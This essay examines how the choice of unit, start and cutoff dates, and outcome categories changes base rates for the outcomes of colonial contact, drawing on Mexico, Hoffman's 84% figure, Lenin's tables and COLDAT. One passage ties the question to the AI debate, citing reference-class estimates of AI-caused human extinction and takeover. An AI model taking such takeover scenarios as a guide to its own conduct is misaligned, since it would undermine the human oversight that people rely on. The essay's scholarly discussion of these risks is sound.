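# Counting the Outcomes of Colonial Contact: How Units, Dates and Categories Change the Base Rate

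## What is counted when colonial contacts are counted

Colonial contact is the start of sustained dealings between two societies, one much stronger than the other in technology or organisation. European states, companies and settlers made many such contacts in the Americas, Africa, Asia and the Pacific between the fifteenth and twentieth centuries, and non-European empires made others. Some of the weaker societies perished, many came under foreign rule, some merged into other peoples, and some kept their independence or won it back. Historians and social scientists have tried to measure how often each outcome occurred. Their figures differ widely, largely because they define a case differently, follow cases over different years and classify outcomes in different ways.

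Mexico shows how much the answer for a single territory can vary. When Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast in 1519, the strongest power in the region was the Mexica state, the core of the Aztec empire, with its capital at Tenochtitlan, on the site of today's Mexico City. Two years later, Spanish soldiers and a far larger force of native allies, many of them from the rival state of Tlaxcala, took the city and ended the Mexica state. Most of the native population died over the following century, chiefly in epidemics. Spain ruled until 1821, and Mexico has been independent since. Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica, still had 1,651,958 speakers aged three and over in 2020, according to census figures in *Población indígena hablante de náhuatl en México 2010 2020*. Indigenous Mexico's *How Many Languages Are Spoken in Mexico?* recounts that the conquest even widened the language's range, because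 the Spaniards took Nahuatl speakers with them when they settled the west and the north.

Mexico would therefore be correctly counted as a conquest in a table of states, a catastrophe in a table of populations, a case of survival in a table of languages, and independent for two centuries in a table of present-day countries.

### Base rates and the reference-class problem

A base rate is the share of past cases in some class, called the reference class, that ended in a given way. Forecasters use it as the starting estimate for a new case. If 30 of 100 conquered kingdoms later regained self-government, the base rate of recovery for conquered kingdoms is 30%.

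Any event belongs to many classes, and the outcome in question has a different frequency in each. The fall of Tenochtitlan belongs among Spanish conquests, wars against centralised farming states, first encounters with Old World diseases, and events on the soil of what is now a sovereign country. In the last of these classes the rate of eventual independence is 100%, because the class is defined by present-day sovereignty. A narrow class resembles the new case more closely but contains few examples, while a broad class contains more examples that resemble it less. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions has some version of it, not only the theory that equates probability with frequency, as many had thought. On Hájek's account, part of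 the problem goes away if we accept that a probability is always relative to a condition, so that "the" base rate of destruction has no value until somebody names the class. Which class to rely on when making a decision remains an open question.

In biology, the same extinctions give different rates depending on the class used. According to Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, about half of all megafauna species (large animals) went extinct shortly after humans arrived. The rate for the class "arrival of humans" is therefore 50%. It falls to 6.25% when averaged over the eight living species of great apes, only one of which is known to have caused extinctions, and to about 0.1% over some 450 species of primates.

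Much of the current interest in a colonial base rate comes from the debate about advanced AI, in which both sides cite the colonial record. Freitas-Groff collected other reference classes for the same purpose, because good forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust. These classes gave starting estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2070 that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Critics call this kind of argument over reference classes "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person needs to reach a high or a low figure.

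In a colonial count, three choices fix the class: the unit, the dates and the outcome categories.

### The unit

The unit of counting, or what is treated as one case, may be a square kilometre, a person, a polity, a people, a language or a present-day country. A polity is any self-governing political body, from a chiefdom to an empire. A people is a group that sees itself as one by descent, culture or language, whether or not it has a state. The choice of unit determines how much weight each place or group gets. Counting by land gives a large, almost empty desert more weight than a small, crowded river delta, and counting by persons reverses the order. Counting by polities gives a chiefdom of two thousand people the same weight as the Inca empire.

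Even after choosing a unit, a researcher must decide where one case ends and the next begins. Indigenous Navigator reports 68 native languages in Mexico, with at least 364 variants. Indigenous Mexico lists 30 variants of Nahuatl, one of the 68, so its survival could count as one case or as many as 30. Counting by village can also show losses that a national total hides. In the municipality of Texcoco, east of Mexico City, the number of Nahuatl speakers in the village of San Jerónimo Amanalco rose from 1,361 in 2010 to 1,701 in 2020, while the number in San Juan Tezontla fell from two to one over the same period.

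Present-day countries are the most convenient unit, because statistics for them are plentiful, but also the most selective. *Introducing COLDAT* (Becker 2019), which presents a dataset of the years in which today's countries were European colonies, starts from the 151 non-European states that existed at the end of 2016. Such a table can include Mexico but not the Mexica state, or any other polity that has no present-day successor.

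### Start and cutoff dates

A count needs a starting year for each case, but contact is seldom a single event. MSU Department of Anthropology's *Rethinking "contact"* (2026) describes research on the earliest European trade goods in Michigan. The archaeologist, Dr. Yann, concluded that the finds fit a series of strategies rather than one moment of contact, as Native American communities dealt with Europeans and their goods on their own terms and changed their approach over time. In *Culture Contact or Colonialism?*, Silliman (2017) wanted archaeologists of North America to distinguish more sharply between contact and colonialism. The distinction affects the count because a trader may visit for a season, while a governor may collect taxes for decades. If a case is dated from the trader's arrival, the record will include long periods in which the weaker side lost very little.

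In the datasets that Becker compared, the start of Portuguese colonisation in Mozambique ranges from 1505 to 1885. Portugal left in 1975, so Mozambique was a colony for between 90 and 470 years, depending on the dataset. The dates differ partly because colonisers often held the coast long before they reached the interior, if they reached it at all, and a single date for a whole country hides that difference.

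A count also has a cutoff date, the year for which each outcome is recorded. Mexico counts as a subject territory if the cutoff is 1800 and as an independent country if it is 1822. This is an instance of censoring, in which the count stops before a case reaches its final outcome. Suppose that ten peoples come under foreign rule in the same year. A century later, two have died out and eight still live under the conqueror. A historian writing at that moment will put destruction at 20% and independence at zero. During the second century, one more people dies out, five regain self-government and two remain subjects, so the figures are now 30% and 50%. The first historian's figures were correct at the time, but they showed only that eight peoples were still under foreign rule after a hundred years, not that they were subjugated for good.

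Five hundred years after colonial contact, it is still uncertain whether Nahuatl will survive. The share of Mexicans aged five and over who speak an indigenous language fell from 16.0% in 1930 to 6.6% in 2015, according to INEGI, Mexico's national statistics institute, so the shift to Spanish continued long after Spanish rule ended. The number of Nahuatl speakers grew by about 4% between 2010 and 2020, but Mexico's population grew faster. Speakers of indigenous languages are also older than other Mexicans. INEGI (2024) found that 35.1% of them were aged fifty or over, against 27.0% of non-speakers, and only 15.1% were under fifteen, against 20.4%. In a 2025 speech, Secihti (2025), the Mexican science ministry, warned that Nahuatl may have a loss rate of 50% and that its large number of speakers does not guarantee its future. The speech is an imprecise source, since it gives the number of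 speakers as close to a million, well below the census figure, but the age structure is consistent with its warning. A count of surviving languages would include Nahuatl if the cutoff were 2026, but might not if it were 2126.

### Four outcomes that overlap

Destruction is the end of a people as a community, by death or dispersal. Losing a state does not by itself count as destruction. The Mexica lost theirs in 1521, but their descendants and language survived. Subjugation is survival under the rule of outsiders. Assimilation is the survival of descendants who have taken on the language or identity of another people. Independence is self-government, whether a society kept it throughout or regained it later, and anyone counting it has to specify whose self-government they mean.

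One people can fall under several of these headings in the same year. INEGI (2025) estimated from a 2023 survey that 39.2 million Mexicans identify as indigenous, 7.4 million speak an indigenous language and 7.0 million do both. Some 32 million people therefore identify as indigenous but don't speak an indigenous language, and about 400,000 speak one but don't identify as indigenous. Of those who identify as indigenous, 82% count as assimilated if the test is language, but none do if the test is identity.

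The number of people counted as indigenous by identity varies widely between surveys. Indigenous Navigator reports that 23.2 million people identified as indigenous in the 2020 census. Cuarto Poder's *Volver a conocernos* (2026), an article on the results of INEGI's *Encuesta Intercensal (EIC) 2025*, puts the figure at about 24 million for late 2025. No population grows by sixteen million in three years and then loses fifteen million in two, so the three surveys can hardly have measured the same thing, whether because of the wording of the question or the sampling. The number of speakers stayed close to 7.4 million in all three, which makes language the steadier measure, though it misses most of the people who consider themselves indigenous.

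If independence is counted as an outcome, the count must specify who became independent. In 1821 power passed from Madrid to Mexico City, and mostly to people of Spanish or mixed descent. In 1965 the sociologists Pablo González Casanova and Rodolfo Stavenhagen applied the term "internal colonialism" to Mexico, meaning that indigenous people there still lived in a colonial relation, now with their own country's government and elites. *Los pueblos indígenas en el primer Informe presidencial* (Gómez, 2025) discusses the current national development plan, which makes it a priority to transform the Mexican state so that indigenous autonomy and self-determination become principles of policy. That priority implies that independence did not bring this change about.

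A Nahua town can be subject to outsiders, partly assimilated and part of an independent nation at the same time. Recording every label that applies produces shares that add up to more than 100%, while recording only one label per case requires a rule for choosing it. The town is classified as subjugated if the rule uses the worst status since contact, but as independent if it uses the present status of the town's country.

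### Legal forms of foreign rule

Foreign control took several legal forms, and researchers differ on which ones they count as foreign rule. A colony in the narrow sense is a territory that a foreign power governs as its possession. A protectorate keeps its own ruler but leaves foreign affairs and defence to the protecting power. A mandate was a territory that the League of Nations assigned to an outside power, which had a duty to lead it towards independence. A dominion, such as Canada or Australia, ran its own domestic affairs while Britain kept some influence over it. A semi-colony, such as China or Persia around 1900, was formally independent but under strong foreign control.

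Narrow definitions leave most of these out. The historian Dane Kennedy defines colonialism as the imposition of "direct rule over another people". *Colony and Empire, Colonialism and Imperialism* (2023) points out that most readers would accept this wording just as readily as a definition of empire. Applied strictly, Kennedy's definition excludes any protectorate whose own ruler still governed. The historian Jürgen Osterhammel also distinguishes colonies from protectorates and informal spheres of influence, according to a preface quoted in the encyclopedia article *Colonial rule*.

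Becker uses a much wider definition, in which a colony is a territory whose domestic or foreign affairs a European state dominates and whose population the coloniser treats as inferior. This includes protectorates and mandates and, read literally, could also cover a semi-colony like Persia. The four datasets that Becker merged differ in how they treat dominions. Three date the end of British colonial rule in Canada to 1866 or 1867, around the time the dominion was created. The fourth, which classes dominions as colonies, dates it to 1919.

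## Measurements of empire by land area and by population

The best-known figure for the extent of European expansion measures land. Hoffman (2015), in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, reported that by 1914 Europeans had gained control of 84% of the globe. Scheidel (2017), in a review of the same title, gave the figure as four-fifths of the world's land outside Antarctica. The 84% is a share of the earth's surface, much of which was not a colony in 1914, so it does not give a base rate of 84 conquests in every 100 contacts.

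### The 84% figure

Hoffman, an economic historian, took the number from Daniel Headrick's *The Tools of Empire* (1981). Headrick took it from *Economics and Empire* (1973) by the historian D. K. Fieldhouse, who counted both colonies and "one-time colonies" and arrived at 84.4% of all land. Fieldhouse gave no source, so Hoffman repeated the calculation using the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and present-day reference websites. He got 83.0% to 84.4%, which suggests the arithmetic is sound.

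According to one of Hoffman's notes, the total includes Europe itself (8% of the world's land), the Russian Empire, and the former colonies in the Americas, many of which had been independent for ninety years or more. It excludes Antarctica and the non-European parts of the Ottoman Empire. Fieldhouse's wording does not fit Europe, which was neither a colony nor a former colony of the European powers. But the top of Hoffman's range, with Europe included, matches Fieldhouse's figure to the decimal, so Fieldhouse presumably included Europe too.

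A base rate for contacts between Europeans and others should exclude Europe's own land. Removing it makes little difference, since 76 of the remaining 92 percentage points is still 83%. The former colonies matter much more. They are in the total because the count is cumulative. A territory is added when it first comes under European control and is never removed, so the share cannot fall when a society regains its independence. Mexico, independent since 1821, is still counted in 1914.

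This suits Hoffman's purpose, which is to explain why Europeans, and not the Chinese, Japanese, Ottomans or South Asians, came to dominate so much of the world. The full reach of European power matters more to that question than the territories Europeans still governed in 1914. It would also be strange to leave the United States or Argentina out of a record of conquest because their settlers had broken with London or Madrid.

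The abstract of Hoffman's introduction says that between 1492 and 1914 "Europeans conquered 84 percent of the globe", but "conquered" does not fit all of that territory. The figure includes Europe itself, which Europeans did not acquire by colonial conquest in those years. Hoffman also concedes in another note that they did not win all their overseas territory militarily, although the threat of force always backed their claims. Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, an interview with Hoffman, contrasts Europe's 8% of the landmass with the more than 80% of the world that Europeans "conquered or colonized", although the larger figure includes Europe. Hoffman also said there that really only China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire had escaped becoming European colonies by 1914. That list omits Persia, Siam (now Thailand), Abyssinia (now Ethiopia) and Liberia, among others.

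The literary scholar Edward Said changed the meaning further in *Culture and Imperialism*, where he wrote that by 1914 Europe held roughly 85% of the earth as "colonies, protectorates, dependencies, dominions, and commonwealths". The 85% includes Brazil, the United States and France, and none of those terms describes them in 1914. The number is defensible as the share of land that was European or had at some time been under European control.

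### Claimed and effective control

For 1800, the figure itself is uncertain, as well as its label. Fieldhouse put the European share at 35%, again without a source. Hoffman's own estimates, which also include Europe and former colonies, run from 36% to 51%, depending on how much of the land Europeans claimed in the Americas and Russian Asia they actually controlled. Hoffman kept the 35% because it was lower, which was the cautious choice for an argument that Europeans had already taken a great deal of land before they industrialised.

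The 15-point gap between Hoffman's low and high estimates represents about 20 million km², or twice the area of Europe. European maps showed this land as part of an empire, but many of the people living there governed themselves and may have had few dealings with the power that claimed them. In 1800, they would be counted as subjects if the measure is territorial claims, but as independent if it is effective control. Outside Europe, the estimates range from 30% to 47%.

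Whether claimed or held land is counted also affects how fast the empires seem to have grown. Said wrote that in 1800 Western powers claimed 55% of the earth's surface but held about 35%, and that by 1878 the proportion was 67%, "a rate of increase of 83,000 square miles per year". By 1914, in the same account, the annual rate had risen to 240,000 square miles. The 83,000 figure fits only if growth is measured from the 55% claimed. Growth from 55% to 67% over 78 years comes to about 80,000 square miles a year, while growth from 35% to 67% comes to about 212,000. If the 67% is land actually held, expansion was nearly as fast before 1878 as after it, and much of the earlier expansion consisted of states taking control of land they already claimed.

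British figures have the same problem. Henry C. Morris's *The History of Colonisation* (1900) gives Britain's possessions as 2.5 million square miles in 1860 and 7.7 million in 1880. Vladimir Lenin concluded from these figures, in *Imperialism, the Highest Stage of Capitalism* (1917), that this was Britain's period of enormous colonial conquest. But Britain's territories in Australia and the Americas (chiefly Canada) alone covered 6.3 million square miles in 1876, and Britain had claimed nearly all of that land well before 1860. Most of the increase must therefore come from a change in what the compilers counted as British.

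People at the time knew that such numbers were unreliable. The English economist J. A. Hobson listed recent acquisitions in *The Measure of Imperialism*, a chapter of a 1902 book on imperialism, but warned that "paper 'partitions'" of Africa and Asia were often obscure and that some of the areas and populations were highly speculative. Official terms also shifted gradually from "hinterland" to "protectorate", which often hid what was going on. Hobson tried to include only territories that had come under a power's definite political control.

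The independent share of mainland Southeast Asia in 1900 depends on how Siam's land is counted. According to the German geographer Alexander Supan, the independent part covered 634,000 km², or 30% of the region. But Supan added that the colonial powers had guaranteed Siam only 239,000 km², or 11%. The rest was independent for the time being, but Britain and France were still advancing in the area.

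A claim could also fail. *Europe and Africa* describes Abyssinia as an Italian protectorate from 1889 to 1896 that resumed full sovereignty after defeating an Italian army. A table of African protectorates would therefore have included Abyssinia in 1895 but not in 1897. By 1914 European states had occupied or secured control over 10.94 million of Africa's 11.51 million square miles, or 95%, and only Abyssinia and Liberia had kept their independence.

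### Colonies held at a single date

The alternative to a cumulative count is to add up the territories that were colonies in a single year. Supan did this in *Die territoriale Entwicklung der europäischen Kolonien* (1906), a history of the growth of Europe's colonies that also covered the possessions of the United States.

| Share of land in colonial possession | 1876 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10.8% | 90.4% |
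| Polynesia | 56.8% | 98.9% |
| Asia | 51.5% | 56.6% |
| Australia | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Americas | 27.5% | 27.2% |

The American row differs most from a cumulative count. European states had at some time claimed practically all of the Americas, but by 1876 most of the land belonged to independent republics and the independent Empire of Brazil. Canada made up most of the 27% that was still colonial. With a cutoff date of 1876, nearly nine-tenths of Africa counts as free of colonial rule, almost four centuries after the Portuguese first sailed round it.

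The Asian figure depends heavily on Russia. Of the 25.0 million km² of Asia that Supan counted as colonial in 1900, Russia held 17.3 million, most of it in Siberia. Without Russia's holdings, the colonial share of Asia falls from 57% to about 17%. Whether Siberia was a colony depends on the definition. Russia acquired its territories "almost exclusively by adjacence", as Said put it, while Britain and France crossed oceans to reach theirs, but the peoples of Siberia still came under the rule of outsiders.

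Lenin extended this kind of count to the whole world as of 1914, using the latest edition of Otto Hübner's *Geographical and Statistical Tables*, a German reference work. Six great powers (Britain, Russia, France, Germany, the United States and Japan) had colonies covering 65.0 million km². Belgium, the Netherlands and other smaller powers had a further 9.9 million. Together, these colonies covered 74.9 million km², or 56% of the world's 133.9 million km² excluding the polar regions.

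Lenin's table treats overland expansion inconsistently. It counts Siberia as colonial territory but the American West as part of the United States' home territory, although Russia and the United States had both expanded their frontiers by taking land from native peoples. Counting Asiatic Russia as home territory too lowers the colonial share to 43%.

The same statistics can be used to reconstruct the 84% figure. The colonies of European countries and the United States, excluding Japan's, covered 56% of the world's land. Adding the independent states of the Americas (23%) and Europe (7%) gives 86%. This is slightly above Hoffman's range, partly because the colonial figures include Arctic islands that Lenin's world total apparently omits. About a third of the land counted in the 84% figure was therefore not under colonial rule in 1914, even if Siberia is classed as a colony.

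Other authors count a different set of empires. Etemad's *Possessing the World*, a study of colonisation from the eighteenth to the twentieth century, includes Japan's empire with those of Europe and the United States. Including Japan hardly changes the total, since its colonies covered only 0.3 million km² in 1914. Including Asiatic Russia changes it far more. Colonies and the former colonies in the Americas together made up 79% of the world's land with Asiatic Russia and 66% without it, by Hübner's areas.

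In *Civilization*, Ferguson (2011) counted home countries separately from possessions. In 1913 the possessions of the Western empires covered 48% of the world's land, and the home countries another 10%. In the text Ferguson combined the two, writing that eleven Western empires, including Russia and the United States, "controlled nearly three-fifths of all territory and population". This wording counts the English as subjects of the British Empire in the same sense as Bengalis. The 48% is lower than Lenin's 56%, although both counts include Russia. The treatment of polar land may explain some of the gap, since adding it back to the world total would lower Lenin's share to 51%.

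### Counting people instead of land

In Lenin's table, colonies made up 56% of the land but 34% of the population, or 568.7 million of 1,657 million people. The six great powers had 523.4 million colonial subjects and the smaller powers had 45.3 million. Ferguson's figures are similar, with 31% of humanity in the possessions and 26% in the home countries.

The colonial share is higher by land area than by population because the empires included some of the most sparsely populated places on earth. Asiatic Russia, Australia and Britain's territories in the Americas together made up a quarter of all land outside the polar regions but had under 3% of the world's people. If Asiatic Russia is not counted as colonial, the land share falls by 13 percentage points and the population share by only two.

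India has the opposite effect. Britain's possessions in Asia had 324.8 million inhabitants in 1914, nearly all of them in British India, which then included Burma. These possessions made up 7% of all colonial land but held 57% of colonial subjects. If Britain had never ruled in Asia and nothing else had changed, colonies would still have covered 52% of the world's land, but they would have held 15% of its people instead of 34%.

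China was as populous as India but was not a colony. In Lenin's table, it is a semi-colony, as are Persia and Turkey. The three together had 361.2 million people, 329.6 million of them in China. Adding the semi-colonies to the colonies raises the share of humanity under foreign domination from 34% to 56%. The share of land rises less, from 56% to 67%.

There were reasons to include Persia, China and Turkey in measurements of empire. An agreement of 1907 gave Russia a sphere of influence of 790,000 km² in Persia and Britain one of 355,000 km², together about 70% of the country. Lenin thought that Persia was already almost completely a colony and that China and Turkey were becoming colonies. None of the three became a colony, although the Ottoman Empire lost its Arab provinces and Japan later occupied much of China. These outcomes were still unknown when the count was made in 1914, a problem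 called censoring, and Lenin predicted them wrongly.

Once financial and diplomatic dependence counts as domination, it is also hard to decide which countries to exclude. Lenin described Argentina as another form of dependent country because of its debts to London, and said Portugal had been a British protectorate in all but name for over two hundred years. Portugal had 9.3 million colonial subjects of its own in 1914, so on this view it counts as both a colonial power and a dominated country.

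The following table applies several definitions to the same statistics for 1914. Only the choice of what to include changes from row to row.

| What counts as colonised or controlled | Share of land | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Colonies in 1914, without Asiatic Russia | 43% | 32% |
| Colonies in 1914 | 56% | 34% |
| Colonies and former colonies in the Americas, without Asiatic Russia | 66% | 43% |
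| Colonies in 1914 plus China, Persia and Turkey | 67% | 56% |
| European and US colonies, former colonies in the Americas, and Europe itself | 86% | 71% |

The last row uses the definition behind the 84% figure. Measured by population, that definition gives 71%, and much of that is people living in Europe. Outside Europe, territories that in 1914 were or had been under European or American control held about 60% of the population and about 85% of the land.

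Population share is a better measure than land area of how likely a randomly chosen person outside Europe was to live under colonial rule in 1914. As evidence about how contacts between unequal societies turn out, it is much weaker than its huge numbers make it seem. India and China together had 39% of the world's people, on 12% of its land. Indians did not come under British rule independently of one another, so 300 million subjects are not 300 million separate observations. The population share therefore depends largely on the outcomes of two cases, and one of them, China, can be classified as either colonised or not colonised.

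An empire's recorded population can rise without any new conquest. The Dutch possessions in Asia covered the same 1.52 million km² in 1876 and 1900, but their recorded population grew from 24.2 million to 37.5 million, through births, better counting or both. In some places the numbers were little more than guesses. Hobson credited Belgium with 30 million colonial subjects at the end of the nineteenth century, almost all in the Congo. Supan gave the Congo 19 million in 1900, and Hübner gave it 15 million in 1914. Many people died there under colonial rule, but these estimates are too far apart to establish how many. The discrepancy hardly matters for the world total, since the gap of 15 million between the highest and lowest estimates was less than 1% of the world's population.

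A more serious difficulty is that a population count of the lands Europeans took over includes settlers and their descendants as well as the people Europeans conquered. Supan's second, broader tally for around 1900, which included the independent Americas and Siberia, came to 98.9 million km² and 665.6 million inhabitants, of whom 105.4 million were white. In the territories that Supan classed as colonies of migration, chiefly North America, Siberia and Central Asia, whites made up 93.9 million of 108.9 million people.

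Measuring by population also gives the least weight to the peoples who suffered most, because it leaves out the dead and the descendants they would have had. Australia had about four million recorded inhabitants in 1900, most of them settlers. It accounted for 0.25% of the world's population but nearly 6% of its land. Land is the fairer unit in this respect, because a people's territory stays the same size even if conquest or disease destroys them.

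## Datasets that record the colonial past of today's countries

Researchers who compare the long-run effects of colonialism on growth, schooling or democracy usually count present-day countries rather than land or people. In the Colonial Dates Dataset (COLDAT), which Becker introduced in 2019, 128 of 151 non-European countries (85%) came under Western European rule at some time. This is almost the same as Hoffman's 84% of the globe, but the match is a coincidence, because Hoffman's share of land includes Europe and the Russian Empire and COLDAT leaves out both.

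### How COLDAT merges its sources

Becker built COLDAT by merging four existing lists of colonies and dates, without new archival work. Social scientists had several such lists to choose from, and their findings could depend on which one they used. COLDAT covers rule by Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain, and records 165 pairings of a coloniser with a present-day country. Britain accounts for 70 of them, France for 34 and Spain for 27. Thirty-four countries had more than one coloniser, including Cameroon, Equatorial Guinea and Ghana, which each had three.

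One of the four sources is the Correlates of War, a research project that keeps yearly records of states and their dependencies from 1816 onwards. The other three are datasets that accompanied journal articles by Lange, Mahoney and vom Hau (2006), Wimmer and Min (2006) and Olsson (2009). Becker compares how the four sources define colonial rule and when it began and ended.

| Source | What counts as colonial or imperial rule | Start | End |
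|---|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War | The territory has almost no control over its foreign affairs, armed forces, immigration or trade | No stated rule; records begin in 1816 | No stated rule |
| Lange and colleagues | The coloniser installs economic, political and cultural institutions | Enduring control | Defeat or withdrawal of the colonial authorities |
| Wimmer and Min | A core region rules peripheries through a central bureaucracy, with an ethnic or cultural ranking of rulers and ruled | Administration by an occupying force, a garrison meant to expand control, or the status of protectorate or colony, whichever came first | A written constitution makes a national group sovereign |
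| Olsson | A Western power creates a lasting political organisation outside Europe by conquest or settlement | Western colonisers become the main political power | Independence |

These rules treat a coastal fort differently. Wimmer and Min ignored posts that only protected foreign traders, so they count a fort as the start of colonial rule only if its garrison was there to extend military control. Olsson used the year in which Westerners became the strongest political force in the region, which could be centuries before anyone declared a colony. The rules can also give different end dates, because a country that gained self-government in stages may have adopted a constitution decades before the last colonial officials left.

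Becker's own definition is broad enough to cover all four. Colonial rule begins when an outside power controls a significant part of the territory, with or without a formal declaration, and ends when European control ends. A country's colonial past also includes that of any territory it has permanently absorbed, if the territory makes up more than 5% of the country's area.

No source covers all 165 pairings. The Correlates of War supplied dates for 135, Wimmer and Min for 95, and Lange and colleagues, who studied only the British and Spanish empires, for 55. Olsson supplied 121 start dates and 102 end dates. Becker filled in 25 missing dates by hand, mostly from the CIA's *World Factbook*.

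Our World in Data's *Years a country was a European overseas colony* (2023), which uses a later version of COLDAT, warns that the data omit Dutch rule in Malacca (now in Malaysia) and Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), as well as all Danish and Swedish colonies. In Becker's 2019 list, Portuguese rule in Sri Lanka ends in 1656 and British rule starts in 1798, so the island appears to be free for 142 years, although the Dutch held much of its coast for most of that time. The same list has British rule in the Marshall Islands starting in 1886 and ending in 1885. Neither error affects the share of countries ever colonised, since both countries had other colonial rulers, but anyone counting years of colonial rule would have to correct them.

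### Choosing between conflicting dates

When sources disagree about when colonial rule began or ended, COLDAT offers two ways to choose a date. The mean rule averages the sources' dates. The last-date rule takes the latest one, because by then all the sources agree that colonial rule had begun or ended.

Becker uses Canada to illustrate both methods. Lange and colleagues date the start of British rule to 1686, Wimmer and Min to 1763. Becker discards the Correlates of War's start date of 1816 because it is only the year that dataset's records begin. One source dates the end of British rule to 1866, two to 1867, and the Correlates of War to 1919. Averaging the dates gives British rule from 1724 to 1880, and taking the latest dates gives 1763 to 1919.

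Both periods last 156 years, but one begins and ends 39 years later than the other. With a cutoff date of 1900, Canada is a former colony under the mean rule and still a colony under the last-date rule. The mean dates also correspond to no particular event. Canada gained a new status in 1867 but not in 1880, and Becker acknowledges that an average may fall between events. The appendix to Becker's paper gives different mean dates, 1737 and 1877. Entering 1763 and 1867 one extra time each produces these averages, so the discrepancy is probably a calculation error.

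Start dates for Mozambique range from 1505 to 1885. The last-date rule gives 1885, and the mean rule gives 1695, which is 190 years from either extreme. The earliest date suits a study of Portugal's foothold on the coast and the latest suits a study of its advance inland, but the mean suits neither.

The gap is also large in some populous countries. British rule in India starts in 1803 by the mean rule and in 1857 by the last-date rule, so it lasts 144 years or 90. In Yemen, where Britain had held the port of Aden since 1839, colonial rule lasts 88 years by the mean rule and eight by the last-date rule.

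These are exceptions, since most of the dates agree closely. The correlation between each source's dates and COLDAT's last dates is at least .972, and for Lange and colleagues it is .998. The average difference is under ten years for every source, and under three for the Correlates of War. The correlations somewhat overstate the agreement, because the dates span five centuries and two sources can differ by decades and still correlate highly. COLDAT is also built from the sources Becker compares it with, so where only one of them gives a date, COLDAT necessarily matches it exactly. Still, an average difference of a few years is small for a question such as whether a country was a colony in 1900. The choice of rule matters mainly for start dates, and for countries like Canada that gained self-government in stages.

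Becker recommends the mean for statistical estimates and the last date for selecting cases. Our World in Data uses the last date and calls it the conservative choice. That choice is conservative about when colonial rule began, but it also dates the end of colonial rule later, as in Canada.

### The share of countries ever colonised

COLDAT's figure of 85% refers to eight Western European powers. A second sample helps show how much the figure depends on that list. *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein, 2012) uses its own data on 111 non-European countries with more than half a million inhabitants, which together hold 95.4% of the world's population outside Europe. Western European powers colonised 92 of these countries, or 83%.

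The next table adds the other empires one at a time. Each row counts only the countries that no power in the rows above had ruled.

| Colonial powers included | Becker's 151 countries | Ertan and colleagues' 111 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Western European powers | 128 (85%) | 92 (83%) |
| and Russia | 136 (90%) | 99 (89%) |
| and Japan | 139 (92%) | 101 (91%) |
| and the Ottoman Empire | 140 (93%) | 102 (92%) |
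| and the United States | 140 (93%) | 102 (92%) |

Russia adds the most countries, because it ruled those of Central Asia and the southern Caucasus. Japan adds Taiwan and Korea (two countries in Becker's sample, one in the other). The Ottomans ruled much of the Middle East and North Africa, but Britain, France or Italy later took over most of those lands, so Ottoman rule adds only Saudi Arabia. American rule adds no country, since Spain had already colonised the Philippines and Cuba.

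An end date in COLDAT is the year a European power lost control, which was not always the year the country began to govern itself. Colonial rule in the Philippines ends in 1898, when Spain left, although the United States then governed the islands until 1946. European rule in Namibia ends in 1920, although South Africa then governed the territory for another seventy years.

Other datasets define colonial rule differently. The *Codebook (German/English)* of a dataset from the University of Zurich includes American, Australian, New Zealand, Japanese and Russian rule, but leaves out what it calls "traditional" empire-building, such as that of China and the Ottomans. By this definition, 92% of Becker's countries were colonised. QoG's *Colonial Origin*, a variable distributed by the Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg, covers only Western overseas rule since 1700 and excludes the United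 States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Israel as British settler colonies. If those five count as not colonised, Becker's share falls to 81%. This exclusion would badly distort a count of outcomes for the weaker side, because it removes several of the countries where native peoples lost most of their land.

The two samples disagree on Thailand and Ethiopia. Ertan and colleagues class Thailand as never colonised and Ethiopia as colonised, because of Italy's occupation from 1936 to 1941. Becker's list has Thailand under French rule from 1867 to 1941 and omits Ethiopia. The Thailand entry is odd, since Siam is the standard example of an Asian kingdom that kept its independence. It may result from the rule about absorbed territory, because Thailand annexed parts of French Indochina in 1941, though it had to return them after the war. Cyprus is a former colony in COLDAT, but Our World in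 Data's *Number of countries neither colonized nor colonizer by region* (2023) places it in Europe. Becker's definition does not allow the other countries in Europe to count as colonies, so Ireland and Malta are missing from the record.

Reading the definitions more broadly could raise the share further. South Sudan was part of British-ruled Sudan, Britain controlled Afghanistan's foreign relations for four decades, China ruled Mongolia, and the Portuguese held part of the coast of Oman until 1650. Counting these four countries and Ethiopia, 145 of the 151 countries, or 96%, were under foreign rule at some time. If the semi-colonies China, Persia and Turkey also count, only Japan, Liberia and Nepal are excluded.

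Across all these definitions, the share ranges from 81% to 98%. This range is narrower than the 43% to 86% for land because a country is counted if it was ever under foreign rule, whether for a few years or three centuries.

The share also depends on how many countries the world is divided into. Eight of the countries in Becker's sample are former Soviet republics that became independent in 1991. If they still belonged to the Soviet Union, the Western European share would be 128 of 143, or 90%. British India now accounts for three rows (India, Pakistan and Bangladesh), and Spain's conquest of Central America accounts for several more. Nauru and the other small island states each count as much as India.

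### Which countries escaped colonisation

Applying an 85% base rate to all non-European societies implies that they were equally exposed to colonisation. Ertan and colleagues tested this. They measured each country's development before European expansion by how long ago its people took up farming, how long and how extensively states had existed there by 1500, and which technologies people used in 1500, including writing, the plough, firearms and steel. They also recorded the country's latitude, exposure to malaria, and distance from Europe by land and sea. They measured the sea distance from a port at the north-western tip of France, along the routes ships took before the Suez and Panama canals.

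They then used logit regressions, which estimate how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, here whether a Western European power ever colonised the country. Each of the three development measures, entered separately, lowered the odds. Farming had the strongest result and was the only measure that remained statistically significant when all three were entered together. Countries farther from Europe or from the equator were also less likely to become colonies. A given distance over land deterred colonisers about eleven to sixteen times as much as the same distance by sea, roughly in line with some estimates of relative transport costs before the railway. Malaria had no clear effect on whether a country was colonised, but it delayed colonisation.

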